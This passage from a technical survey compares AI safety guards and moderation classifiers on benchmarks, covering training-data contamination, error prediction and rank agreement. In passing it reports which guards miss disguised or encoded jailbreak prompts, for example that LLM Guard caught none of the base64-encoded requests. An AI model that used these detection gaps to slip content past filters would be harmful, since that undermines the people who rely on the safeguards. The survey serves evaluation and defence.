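A guard can also learn the typical form of an attack instead of its content. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a benchmark, BELLS, to separate the two. It contains 990 plain prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. They tested five specialised systems and several general-purpose language models. The general-purpose models received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

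Some of the specialised systems recognised disguises but not harm. LLM Guard caught none of the plain harmful questions in nine of the 11 categories, and one in 30 in each of the other two. Prompt Guard missed every plain question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised prompts. (The paper's summary table lists this figure under plain prompts, but the results by category show that its two headings are swapped.) According to the researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, these systems also flagged jailbreak templates containing harmless requests, such as one for a hot chocolate recipe.

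The developers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard could fairly say that a jailbreak detector is meant to flag jailbreak templates and that another product should handle plain questions. Mariaccia and colleagues respond that a filter in real use has to deal with both. A stronger objection to LLM Guard is that it caught none of the requests disguised with simple encodings such as base64, which replaces the text with a string of letters and digits. Catching those requests is part of LLM Guard's own job.

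Testing Llama Guard 4 is a fairer way to assess moderation guards, and Mariaccia and colleagues ran it on the plain prompts only. It caught between 43% and 87% of the harmful questions, depending on the category, averaging about 63%. GPT-4 averaged about 85%, but it had also helped to label the dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have favoured it. Policy also explains some of the misses. No system caught more than 47% of the questions in the "expert advice" category, and many policies would allow questions about medicine or law.

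Mariaccia and colleagues' conclusion that general ability matters more than specialised training was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer holds for ordinary moderation. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 newer systems in *BELLS-O*. The best specialised guards and the best general-purpose models both detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, and the specialised guards were about five times as fast. General-purpose models still had higher median detection on three of four jailbreak datasets.

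The newer benchmark is an easier test in some respects, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content and took about 40% of the harmful prompts in most categories from public datasets that some guards may have been trained on. But they had a language model paraphrase each synthetic prompt, so that a guard would be less likely to recognise the style of the model that wrote it.

### Predicting a guard's mistakes

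Operators want to know how often a guard is wrong on their own traffic, but privacy rules may prevent them from reading it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a second model on public, labelled datasets to estimate whether each of a guard's verdicts is correct. It then applies this model to verdicts on texts that no person has read.

Faulkner and colleagues tested three guards with 13 datasets, holding out one at a time. Averaged over the datasets, the guards classified only 58% to 69% of texts correctly, and nearly all of their errors were harmful texts they failed to flag. They missed 46% to 59% of harmful texts but flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones. These figures are not typical of ordinary moderation, because several of the datasets contain prompt injections or attempts to extract passwords, which moderation guards may not be designed to catch.

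The baseline is to trust the guard every time. Compared with that, the best method, which gave GPT-5.4 an instruction and ten examples, was right about more verdicts for every guard:

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Accuracy of the best second model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 |

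When a guard has only two possible verdicts, predicting whether it is right amounts to classifying the text again. If the guard says "safe" and the second model predicts that this is wrong, it has in effect called the text harmful. The 84% for Granite Guardian is therefore also the accuracy an operator would get by reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 rejected. The gain may largely reflect GPT-5.4 being a stronger classifier than a 2-billion-parameter guard. Researchers could test whether the guard's verdict adds anything by asking GPT-5.4 to classify the texts without it.

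The gains were also uneven. With Qwen3Guard, the best method beat the baseline on only six of the 13 held-out datasets, so an operator couldn't be confident that it would help on new traffic. The second models also don't give a reliable estimate of a guard's overall accuracy, because GPT-5.4 gave no usable probabilities and those from the smaller models differed from their actual accuracy by 20 points or more on average.

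The smaller models were better at ranking verdicts from doubtful to trustworthy. An operator could accept the most trustworthy verdicts and send the rest to a more expensive guard. With the best ranking for each guard, Faulkner and colleagues could keep 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. However, they used the held-out data's labels to find the cut-offs for which verdicts to keep, and an operator without labels would have to guess where to set them.

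Stricter privacy makes the task much harder. In one version, the second model received only a noisy string of ones and zeros derived from each text. The model's effect on accuracy ranged from a half-point loss to a three-point gain. At the 10% error limit, it could keep 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of those from the other two guards.

### Mixing origins in training

Training guards on more sources has so far given disappointing results on unfamiliar ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the classifier trained on all six older datasets scored 42.7 on ToxicChat, below the 51.6 of the one trained on ConvAbuse alone. It also caught only 5.1% of jailbreaks, while three of the classifiers trained on a single dataset caught more than 30%. The other datasets seem to have diluted the useful examples or contradicted their labels.

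More recent guards show less harm from mixing training datasets, but little benefit. *GuardReasoner* (2025) compares a guard trained only on WildGuardMix's training data with one trained on a mixture of that and other standard datasets, and finds their performance comparable. *SingGuard-NSFA*, which covers risks from AI agents, got its best results by combining two sources of training data, but the different combinations were only one or two points apart and were tested on benchmarks built for the project.

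Which single dataset a guardrail is trained on may not matter much either, at least for its average score over several benchmarks. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0, with written explanations of the labels. Over seven benchmarks, the average F1 score was 0.841 with WildGuardMix and 0.846 with Aegis 2.0. With 5,000 examples instead of the full datasets, the scores were 0.842 and 0.841.

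This similarity has several possible causes besides robust guards. The same language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations for both datasets, so both guards learned to reason in a similar way. The seven benchmarks also include the test sets of both WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, so each guard was tested on one benchmark from the same source as its training data. The Llama model scored 0.774 before any of this training, so most of its ability to recognise harm didn't come from either dataset. RoBERTa-base started with much less of this ability in 2023, which may be why the choice of training data made so much more difference then.

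One problem with mixing datasets is that the same text can be labelled harmful in one and harmless in another. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, address this by including the relevant policy in each training example. They trained their guard on six datasets with 19 sets of categories between them. Opposite labels no longer conflict, because each is correct under its own policy, and this encourages the guard to use the policy instead of memorising one definition of harm. They report better results on datasets with unfamiliar categories. This approach should help most with differences in policy, and it is less clear that it would help with unfamiliar wording.

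Another option is to vary the format but keep the content the same. *UniGuard* rewrites each of 1,000 public examples as a prompt, a response, a longer conversation and two kinds of record of AI agents at work. Training on these versions raised a small guard's average F1 by 45 points on three benchmarks whose formats it had not seen. Because the training added only 1,000 cases, a gain that large suggests that the original guard had trouble with the format itself.

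Mixing training sources helps most clearly when one of them resembles the target. WildGuard, for example, lost 10.3 F1 points on ToxicChat when its developers left real chat logs out of its training data. But adding a related source doesn't always help. Fomin's probes caught 9.9 points more of one set of email injections when two other injection datasets were left out of their training data. A developer with a few hundred labelled messages from the intended service can use them to check whether a new source helps before adding it, as long as those messages stay out of the training data.

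## Test prompts that leak into training data

The more public datasets a developer uses to train a guard, the more likely the training data is to include prompts from the guard's tests. This contamination can raise the guard's score without making it better at recognising harm. It is hard to measure because the people who build benchmarks and training sets so often reuse each other's data.

### Four degrees of overlap

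Suppose a benchmark contains the question "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" A guard's training data could overlap with it in four ways:

- The data could contain the identical question with its label, so the guard can get it right from memory.
- They could contain a near-copy, such as the same question with "clothing shop" instead of "grocery store".
- They could include the benchmark's training split, which has different questions from the same writers, labelled under the same policy.
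- They could include prompts that a language model wrote after receiving this question as a seed.

Identical items and near-copies are contamination in the strict sense. Training a guard on a benchmark's training split is normal, but its test score then measures only how well it handles a familiar source. Shared seeds are the hardest to trace because prompts derived from a seed may share few words with it.

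Training on a benchmark's training split, even without its test prompts, can make a large difference to a guard's score. Rao and colleagues compared how well 12 systems classified model responses, including BeaverDam, a guard trained only on BeaverTails. BeaverDam had the highest F1 on BeaverTails (89.9) and on the closely related SafeRLHF (72.1), but it ranked tenth on HarmBench (58.4).

Rao and colleagues also retrained WildGuard without the prompts that human annotators had written, which included 3,099 from the training split of Aegis 1.0. F1 on the Aegis 1.0 test set fell from 89.4 to 79.4, barely above the 78.7 that a guard would get by flagging everything. On the other four public prompt benchmarks, F1 changed by at most about three points. GPT-4 had relabelled the prompts, so WildGuard hadn't learned Aegis's own labels, and the extra ten points probably came from familiarity with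 this kind of prompt. The experiment also removed about 6,000 harmless prompts from elsewhere in HH-RLHF, which may have contributed to the drop.

### Why exposure depends on origin

Developers reuse red-teaming prompts because new ones are expensive to collect. Anthropic's collections supplied prompts for the benchmarks BeaverTails and Aegis, and for the training data of WildGuard and the original Llama Guard. Even a new benchmark that draws on the same collections may therefore contain prompts that these guards were trained on.

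Model-generated benchmarks often come with a large training split, because generating more examples costs little. WildGuardMix has 86,759 training items, about 50 for every prompt-response pair in WildGuardTest. When Rao and colleagues removed the synthetic adversarial prompts from WildGuard's training data, the model's F1 on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest fell by 8.4 points, while its average on the public prompt benchmarks fell by 1.5. But removing the plain synthetic prompts slightly raised its overall prompt score on WildGuardTest, so training on data from the same source as the test doesn't always help.

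User logs usually have no official training split, but later datasets draw on them. WildGuardMix's disguised prompts use tactics from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and its training data include 1,888 prompts taken directly from those logs. Some of these prompts could be ToxicChat messages, because ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both include conversations from the Vicuna demo in April 2023.

Training data can imitate small handwritten benchmarks. Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's ten categories, and some of its training responses on answers to XSTest prompts. They then tested WildGuard on XSTest-Resp, where this could have given it an advantage, but there is little sign of one. Removing the plain synthetic prompts from the training data lowered WildGuard's F1 for detecting refusals by 2.6 points on XSTest-Resp, less than the 3.7-point drop on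 WildGuardTest.

### What guards have trained on

The table lists the known training sources of several guards. The entries for Llama Guard, Aegis-Guard, BeaverDam and MD-Judge follow Rao and colleagues' descriptions. The Roblox Guard entry comes from *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025). The entry for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small guard for English and Russian, comes from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026).

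| Guard | Training sources | Benchmarks with related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix, which includes chat logs, HH-RLHF and the Aegis 1.0 training prompts | WildGuardTest, Aegis 1.0; possibly BeaverTails and ToxicChat |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and prompts generated from Roblox's policy | Aegis 1.0 and 2.0, WildGuardTest, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
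| NemoGuard 8B (NVIDIA) | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Aegis-Guard (NVIDIA) | 10,798 HH-RLHF prompts with new responses | Aegis 1.0; possibly BeaverTails |
| Llama Guard 1 and 2 (Meta) | Anthropic's red-team prompts and Meta's own; data not released | BeaverTails; possibly Aegis |
| BeaverDam | BeaverTails | BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 464,092 examples | Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, by the developers' own measurement |
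| MD-Judge | Public and self-generated examples; data not released | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic examples; public sources not named | Undisclosed |

The gap in the Qwen3Guard entry matters because the model's scores are among the highest. Qwen Team says it collected seed prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more, but doesn't say where the seeds came from. If some came from public benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's training data could resemble its tests even if no test prompt was copied.

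Even when developers disclose their training data in detail, it can be debatable whether a benchmark is out-of-domain. Nandwana and colleagues count SafeRLHF as "out-of-domain" for Roblox Guard, which was trained on BeaverTails. Rao and colleagues describe SafeRLHF as sharing its prompts with BeaverTails, although a later version has mostly new ones. Both versions are closely related to the training data, so either is a weak test of how Roblox Guard handles unfamiliar prompts.

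The test prompts in Roblox's own benchmark, RobloxGuard-Eval, shouldn't overlap much with Roblox Guard's synthetic training prompts, because people wrote the former and language models wrote the latter. But both sets follow Roblox's policy, which covers things like directing users to other platforms. Without the synthetic data, Roblox Guard's F1 on this benchmark fell from 79.6 to 20.3. Nandwana and colleagues attribute the high score to robustness "without requiring any task-specific tuning", but the guard had trained on about 174,000 examples generated for this policy. That is a sensible way to build a guard for Roblox, but it gives Roblox Guard an advantage over the other guards on this benchmark.

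### Checking for copies

The simplest check is to search for long word sequences that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) does this for Tri-Guard, a guard for AI agents, and finds no 10-word or 13-word sequences shared between the guard's training data and two agent benchmarks. This is good evidence against long verbatim copies, but the check can't detect paraphrases or copied prompts shorter than ten words.

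Matching shorter sequences catches more copies but still misses some obvious ones. The question about the grocery store contains nine three-word sequences. Changing "grocery store" to "clothing shop" alters four of them, so the two versions share five of 13 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.38. Rao and colleagues removed duplicates from their generated prompts using a threshold of 0.5, which would keep both questions.

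After training HiveTraceGuard-Pro, its developers compared its training data with its benchmarks in this way and found overlap with 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, including 176 verbatim matches among 1,964 prompts. They had already checked candidate training examples against this test set while building the data, but only some stages removed close matches. Overlap with ToxicChat was 3.2% across all 10,166 messages. The developers acknowledge that their check can't detect translated copies, which matters because the guard works in two languages.

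This much overlap would probably raise a score by a few points. Suppose a guard gets every overlapping prompt right from memory and is correct on a share a of the others. If the overlapping share is c, its measured accuracy is:

c + (1 − c) × a

The inflation is therefore c × (1 − a). For a guard with a true accuracy of 80%, the 176 verbatim matches would add at most 1.8 points, and the full 21.3% would add at most 4.3. Many guards' scores on public benchmarks differ by less than that. The effect could also be smaller or even negative, because the training data may label the same prompt differently from the benchmark.

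#### Comparing meanings

To find paraphrases, researchers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each test prompt, they find the most similar training prompt and record a similarity score, which is close to 1 when the two mean nearly the same thing. *TAP* (2026) uses this method to check a system that decides when a language model should refuse. The system's 2,851 training prompts included 256 from HarmBench's training split. Of 144 held-out prompts, only two scored above 0.90, and 78.5% scored no higher than 0.65. The paper concludes that memorised near-copies are unlikely to explain the system's results, but that the system may still have benefited from learning HarmBench's patterns.

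Researchers have not agreed on how similar two prompts must be to count as near-copies. With a cut-off of 0.90, OR-Bench's questions about killing mosquitoes and killing bedbugs would count as unrelated, even though a guard that has learned one will probably get the other right. In *StepGuard* (2026), at least 99.7% of the instructions in the test sets had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more. The paper also measures how similar the training examples are to one another, which provides a useful comparison.

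NVIDIA used a more thorough process for its general-purpose Nemotron 3.5 Super model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It first looked for training examples that resembled benchmark questions, then had an automated judge separate real contamination, such as paraphrases and leaked answers, from harmless similarities in style. NVIDIA removed 20,671 examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the training data but matched 6% of all the benchmark questions. A small share of contaminated training data can therefore affect a much larger share of a benchmark.

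#### Duplicates within and between datasets

Developers can also create overlap by splitting a repetitive dataset at random. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests have a near-copy in the dataset, at a similarity of 0.95. If a developer trained on a random 80% of AdvBench and tested on the rest, at least a third of the test requests would probably have a near-copy in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping prompts from the same conversation or template together when it splits a dataset. It excludes one dataset because every item uses the same template and 53.6% of the labels leaked between training and test.

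Fomin checked the 18 datasets in the leave-one-dataset-out study for overlap and found that exact duplicates across datasets made up 10.5% of the collection. All of these duplicates were harmless prompts, such as common instructions and email headers.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not fully eliminate the leakage from this overlap, although Fomin says it does. If two datasets contain the same harmless prompt, holding out one leaves the other copy in the training data. The held-out false-positive rates may therefore be slightly too low. This fits Fomin's remark that removing duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources.

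The lack of malicious duplicates also does not rule out leakage. AdvBench and HarmBench share no identical requests, yet training on one still improved Fomin's probes on the other.

#### Recording known overlap

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail registry, described in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, lets contributors mark a benchmark score as contaminated. In the documentation's example, a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset has this mark because it was trained on the dataset used to test it. The registry also records whether a score comes from the developer or from a new test, and it does not compare scores that use different dataset versions, label conversions or thresholds.

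Marking overlap improves on the usual table of F1 scores. But contributors can mark only the overlap they know about, so an unmarked score from a guard with undisclosed training data may still be contaminated. A yes-or-no mark also doesn't distinguish a few copied prompts from an entire training split.

### Public prompts against new ones

Richard Young tested ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025). Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57.2 points on newly written prompts, while Granite Guardian 3.2's fell by only 6.5. Young suggests that training-data contamination may be inflating benchmark scores and recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise.

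The two sets differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which affects accuracy. Of the new prompts, 135 are harmful and 10 are harmless. The public pool's mix is less clear because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts across both sets, not the stated 1,445, and the extra 100 are all harmless. If the study left out JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, the totals match, and the public pool has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

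With that mix, a filter that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Its score would drop 32 points even though it had learned nothing from any benchmark.

Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the published accuracies allow an estimate. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
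|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, and most of its correct answers on the public prompts came from letting harmless ones through. When a guard detects so few harmful prompts, its recall can't fall much, so a small drop in recall isn't a good reason to choose it.

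Granite Guardian 3.2 caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it gave the right verdict on only 66% of harmless prompts, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard. Its results may also reflect its output format as much as its judgment. Young reports that it correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and let only 12.5% through. The scoring program probably couldn't read a verdict in its answers to the remaining 38%, since this guard sometimes replied to the prompt instead of classifying it.

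The top three guards in the table had recall at least 30 points lower on the new prompts, so the mix of prompts can't explain their results. Contamination could explain them in principle. Qwen3Guard would need to have memorised about 85% of the public harmful prompts for memorisation alone to account for its drop. That isn't impossible, because the jailbreaks among them had been public for years.

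But WildGuard's recall also fell by about 40 points or more, even though Rao and colleagues don't list any of the three collections that supplied the public harmful prompts among its training sources. WildGuard isn't a perfect control, because the chat logs in its training data may contain some of the same jailbreaks, but its result suggests that a large drop can occur without direct training on the test prompts.

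The new prompts are less explicit than the public ones and use styles that Young expected to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. Many policies would allow a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, but it is an example in a category that Young counts as harmful. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa of 0.89), but that shows only that they applied the same policy.

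Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination, since it could come from differences in style or ability. The study is still good evidence that several leading guards transfer poorly to these new prompts, which is reason enough not to rely on their public scores.

### Tests that could isolate contamination

Matched rewrites would separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty much better. For each public prompt, a writer would produce a new one with the same request, label, length and degree of disguise. Other people would check that the two were equally hard to judge, without knowing which was new. A guard that had memorised the originals should do better on them than on the rewrites.

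Because the prompts come in pairs, evaluators can use McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guards. If a guard gets only the original right in b pairs and only the rewrite right in c pairs, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If b is 60 and c is 30 in a set of 500 pairs, the guard is six points more accurate on the originals, and the statistic is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The rewrites might still be slightly harder by accident. Evaluators could check this by running the same test on a guard that finished training before the originals were published. If that guard was four points less accurate on the rewrites, exposure would explain only about two of the six points.

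Developers who control the training data can run a more direct test by retraining the guard without the overlapping examples. Removing the overlapping prompts from the benchmark and recalculating the score takes less compute, but the remaining prompts may be easier or harder than the ones removed.

Evaluators without access to the training data can test the guard on prompts written after its release. The guard can't have trained on that exact file, but some prompts may still resemble its training data, because people repost old jailbreaks and developers generate new prompts from old seeds. Newer attacks may also be harder. Comparing results on older and newer prompts works best when the messages come from the same service, are labelled under the same policy, and date from shortly before and shortly after the guard's training data were collected.

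Private test sets, such as the one for MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, prevent developers from training on the prompts. But outsiders can't inspect the labels, which matters because many apparent errors by guards turn out to be disputes about labels. The prompts are also hard to keep private when a guard runs only on its developer's servers, because testing it means sending them to the developer.

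Benchmark makers could also use a private set to measure contamination by splitting one pool of prompts at random and publishing half. The two halves would be equally hard on average, so a guard that did clearly better on the public half would probably have trained on it. With 1,000 prompts in each half and accuracy of about 80%, the gap would need to exceed roughly 3.5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

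## Whether guardrail rankings hold across benchmark types

A guard's F1 can fall by 30 points from one benchmark to the next without affecting a developer's choice, as long as the guards' ranking stays the same. If the same guard ranks first on user logs and on model-generated prompts, a developer can use either benchmark to choose. Published scores suggest that the same guards usually rank low across benchmarks, but the guard that ranks first often changes.

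### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how far two benchmarks put the same guards in the same order. Rank the n guards on each benchmark, take the difference d between each guard's two ranks, and calculate:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. With seven guards, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/56.

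The table shows the F1 scores that Qwen Team reported for seven guards from other developers on five English prompt benchmarks, with each guard's rank in brackets. It omits Qwen3Guard to avoid choosing between that model's strict and loose modes.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 (6) | 79.5 (4) | 71.5 (4) | 99.0 (1) | 76.4 (4) |
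| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 (7) | 73.5 (6) | 67.8 (7) | 97.2 (4) | 73.0 (5) |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 (4) | 72.1 (7) | 89.4 (2) | 98.9 (2) | 88.9 (1) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 (5) | 82.1 (1) | 70.3 (5) | 60.6 (6) | 54.2 (7) |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 72.9 (2) | 80.5 (3) | 69.0 (6) | 57.3 (7) | 54.3 (6) |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 (1) | 81.0 (2) | 81.4 (3) | 75.2 (5) | 81.6 (3) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 71.5 (3) | 74.1 (5) | 90.3 (1) | 98.7 (3) | 88.1 (2) |

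The guardrails' rankings on OpenAI Moderation and WildGuardTest are negatively correlated, with a Spearman's ρ of −0.64. In table order, the rank differences are 0, 1, 6, −6, −3, −1 and 3. Their squares add up to 92, so ρ is 1 − 92/56. Two guards account for 72 of the 92. WildGuard is last on OpenAI Moderation and first on WildGuardTest, and the smaller ShieldGemma has the opposite ranks.

| Pair of benchmarks | Σd² | ρ |
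|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest and Aegis | 10 | 0.82 |
| WildGuardTest and HarmBench | 18 | 0.68 |
| ToxicChat and Aegis | 32 | 0.43 |
| ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation | 36 | 0.36 |
| ToxicChat and WildGuardTest | 42 | 0.25 |
| ToxicChat and HarmBench | 80 | −0.43 |
| OpenAI Moderation and WildGuardTest | 92 | −0.64 |
| OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench | 92 | −0.64 |

Qwen Team does not report these correlations. They were calculated for this reference from the team's published scores, as were the other correlations below unless credited otherwise.

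Benchmarks that people or models wrote to be provocative seem at first to rank guardrails similarly, and to rank them differently from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, whose texts are more varied. A developer who picked a guardrail by its WildGuardTest score would choose WildGuard, which comes last on OpenAI Moderation.

### How much seven guards can show

With only seven guards, ρ has to be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation between WildGuardTest and Aegis, at 0.82, reaches that threshold. Even that is weaker evidence than it looks, because testing eight pairs makes it more likely that at least one will reach the threshold by chance. If two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.64 or stronger in either direction would occur about one time in seven.

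A study of a different kind of benchmark shows that results from a small panel of models can be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tests of how safely language models behave as agents. Across seven models, measures of recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random seven-model sets they drew from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

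The seven guards are not independent of one another. Meta made two of them and Google made another two. WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen were both trained on data from WildGuardMix, the dataset that WildGuardTest belongs to. Without these two guards, the correlation between OpenAI Moderation and WildGuardTest weakens from −0.64 to −0.30. Some of the apparent conflict between the two benchmarks therefore comes from these guards' advantage on WildGuardTest.

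Small score differences can also change the correlation. The two ShieldGemma models are 0.1 points apart on WildGuardTest, and swapping their ranks would change the correlation from −0.64 to −0.57. On HarmBench, the top three guards are within 0.3 points of each other. Spearman's formula uses only ranks, so it treats the small gaps between those guards the same as the 22-point gap between fourth and fifth place.

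### Origin as one cause among several

If origin decided the order, benchmarks with similar origins should agree most. They don't, at least in this table. The best agreement is between WildGuardTest, whose prompts GPT-4 wrote, and Aegis, whose prompts people wrote. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are the two that evaluators tend to think of as real-world data, and their correlation is only 0.36. (OpenAI Moderation contains no chat logs, so the two have less in common than their reputations suggest.)

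Differences in policy probably explain part of the pattern. ShieldGemma covers four types of harm, and OpenAI's categories were similarly narrow when it released its benchmark. Both ShieldGemma models do well on that benchmark but rank at the bottom on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, which include many harms outside ShieldGemma's policy. The mix of examples also affects rankings. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so its rankings reflect only recall.

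These causes are hard to separate because they occur together. Prompts written to provoke a chatbot usually cover many types of harm and include a high share of harmful examples, while a sample of ordinary messages has few harmful examples, mostly of a few common types. A correlation between two finished benchmarks therefore measures the combined effect of these causes.

### A larger comparison

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on six benchmarks for 12 existing guards and a new one, LLaDA-Guard. The 12 include three sizes of Qwen3Guard, three of ShieldGemma and two of Granite Guardian. Three of the benchmarks, PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest-Resp, test guards on responses.

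Lek and colleagues calculated F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 for every guard. They also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a guard's precision across all possible cut-offs. It therefore measures how well the guard's scores separate harmful from harmless texts.

The next table gives the correlations for all 12 guards, then for the nine that remain without Granite Guardian 2B, ShieldGemma 2B and ShieldGemma 27B. Those three have the lowest F1 on both ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

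| Pair of benchmarks | F1, 12 guards | F1, 9 guards | AUPRC, 12 guards | AUPRC, 9 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| ToxicChat and BeaverTails | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails | 0.03 | −0.93 | 0.38 | −0.17 |

The simple pattern in the smaller table does not hold. ToxicChat, a sample of user messages, agrees closely with PKU-SafeRLHF, whose prompts mostly came from language models. It agrees with PKU-SafeRLHF better than BeaverTails does (0.75), even though the same research group built PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails with similar methods.

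Among the nine stronger guards, the F1 ranking on BeaverTails is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking on OpenAI Moderation, with a correlation of −0.93. Llama Guard 3 ranks first on OpenAI Moderation and last on BeaverTails, while the three Qwen3Guard models take the last three places on OpenAI Moderation and the top three on BeaverTails. These three models are versions of one guard and so are not separate pieces of evidence, but the correlation is still −0.96 when only the largest is kept.

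Most of this reversal seems to come from the guards' thresholds. The correlation weakens from −0.93 to −0.17 when AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold, replaces F1. A guard that flags readily scores well on BeaverTails, where the policy is broad and more than half the labels are "unsafe", but the same behaviour lowers its score on OpenAI Moderation. An operator could therefore remove much of the disagreement by adjusting each guard's threshold.

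Benchmarks still rank guards somewhat differently by AUPRC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The correlation in AUPRC between ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation is 0.30, which is low for two benchmarks that both test prompts. ShieldGemma 9B has the best AUPRC of all 12 guards on OpenAI Moderation but the tenth-best on BeaverTails.

#### The same guard in two tables

A guard's rank can also depend heavily on who tested it. ShieldGemma 27B has an F1 of 30.2 on ToxicChat in Lek and colleagues' table but 72.9 in Qwen Team's, where it ranks second of seven. The other five guards in both tables keep the same order on ToxicChat, and their scores differ by about one point at most. The two teams must have run ShieldGemma 27B differently, perhaps with a different prompt or cut-off. Its low score in Lek and colleagues' table contributes to the 0.52 for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation,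 since it also ranks eleventh of 12 on OpenAI Moderation.

### Agreement on weak guards, disagreement on strong ones

In Lek and colleagues' table, the agreement between ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation comes entirely from three poorly performing guards. The same thing happens in two other sets of results.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares 15 guards in detail. Their F1 scores on ToxicChat and on Aegis 2.0 prompts correlate at 0.47, but the correlation drops to −0.06 without the three Llama Guard models that rank last on both. The other 12 guards all score between 0.82 and 0.87 on Aegis 2.0, and the published scores have only two decimal places, so the order of these guards on that benchmark may be mostly noise.

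*CourtGuard* tests nine guards besides its own system. The table gives their F1 scores on three of its samples.

| Guard | WildGuard data (450 items) | BeaverTails (180 items) | ToxicChat (270 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| JailJudge, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
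| xGuard | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

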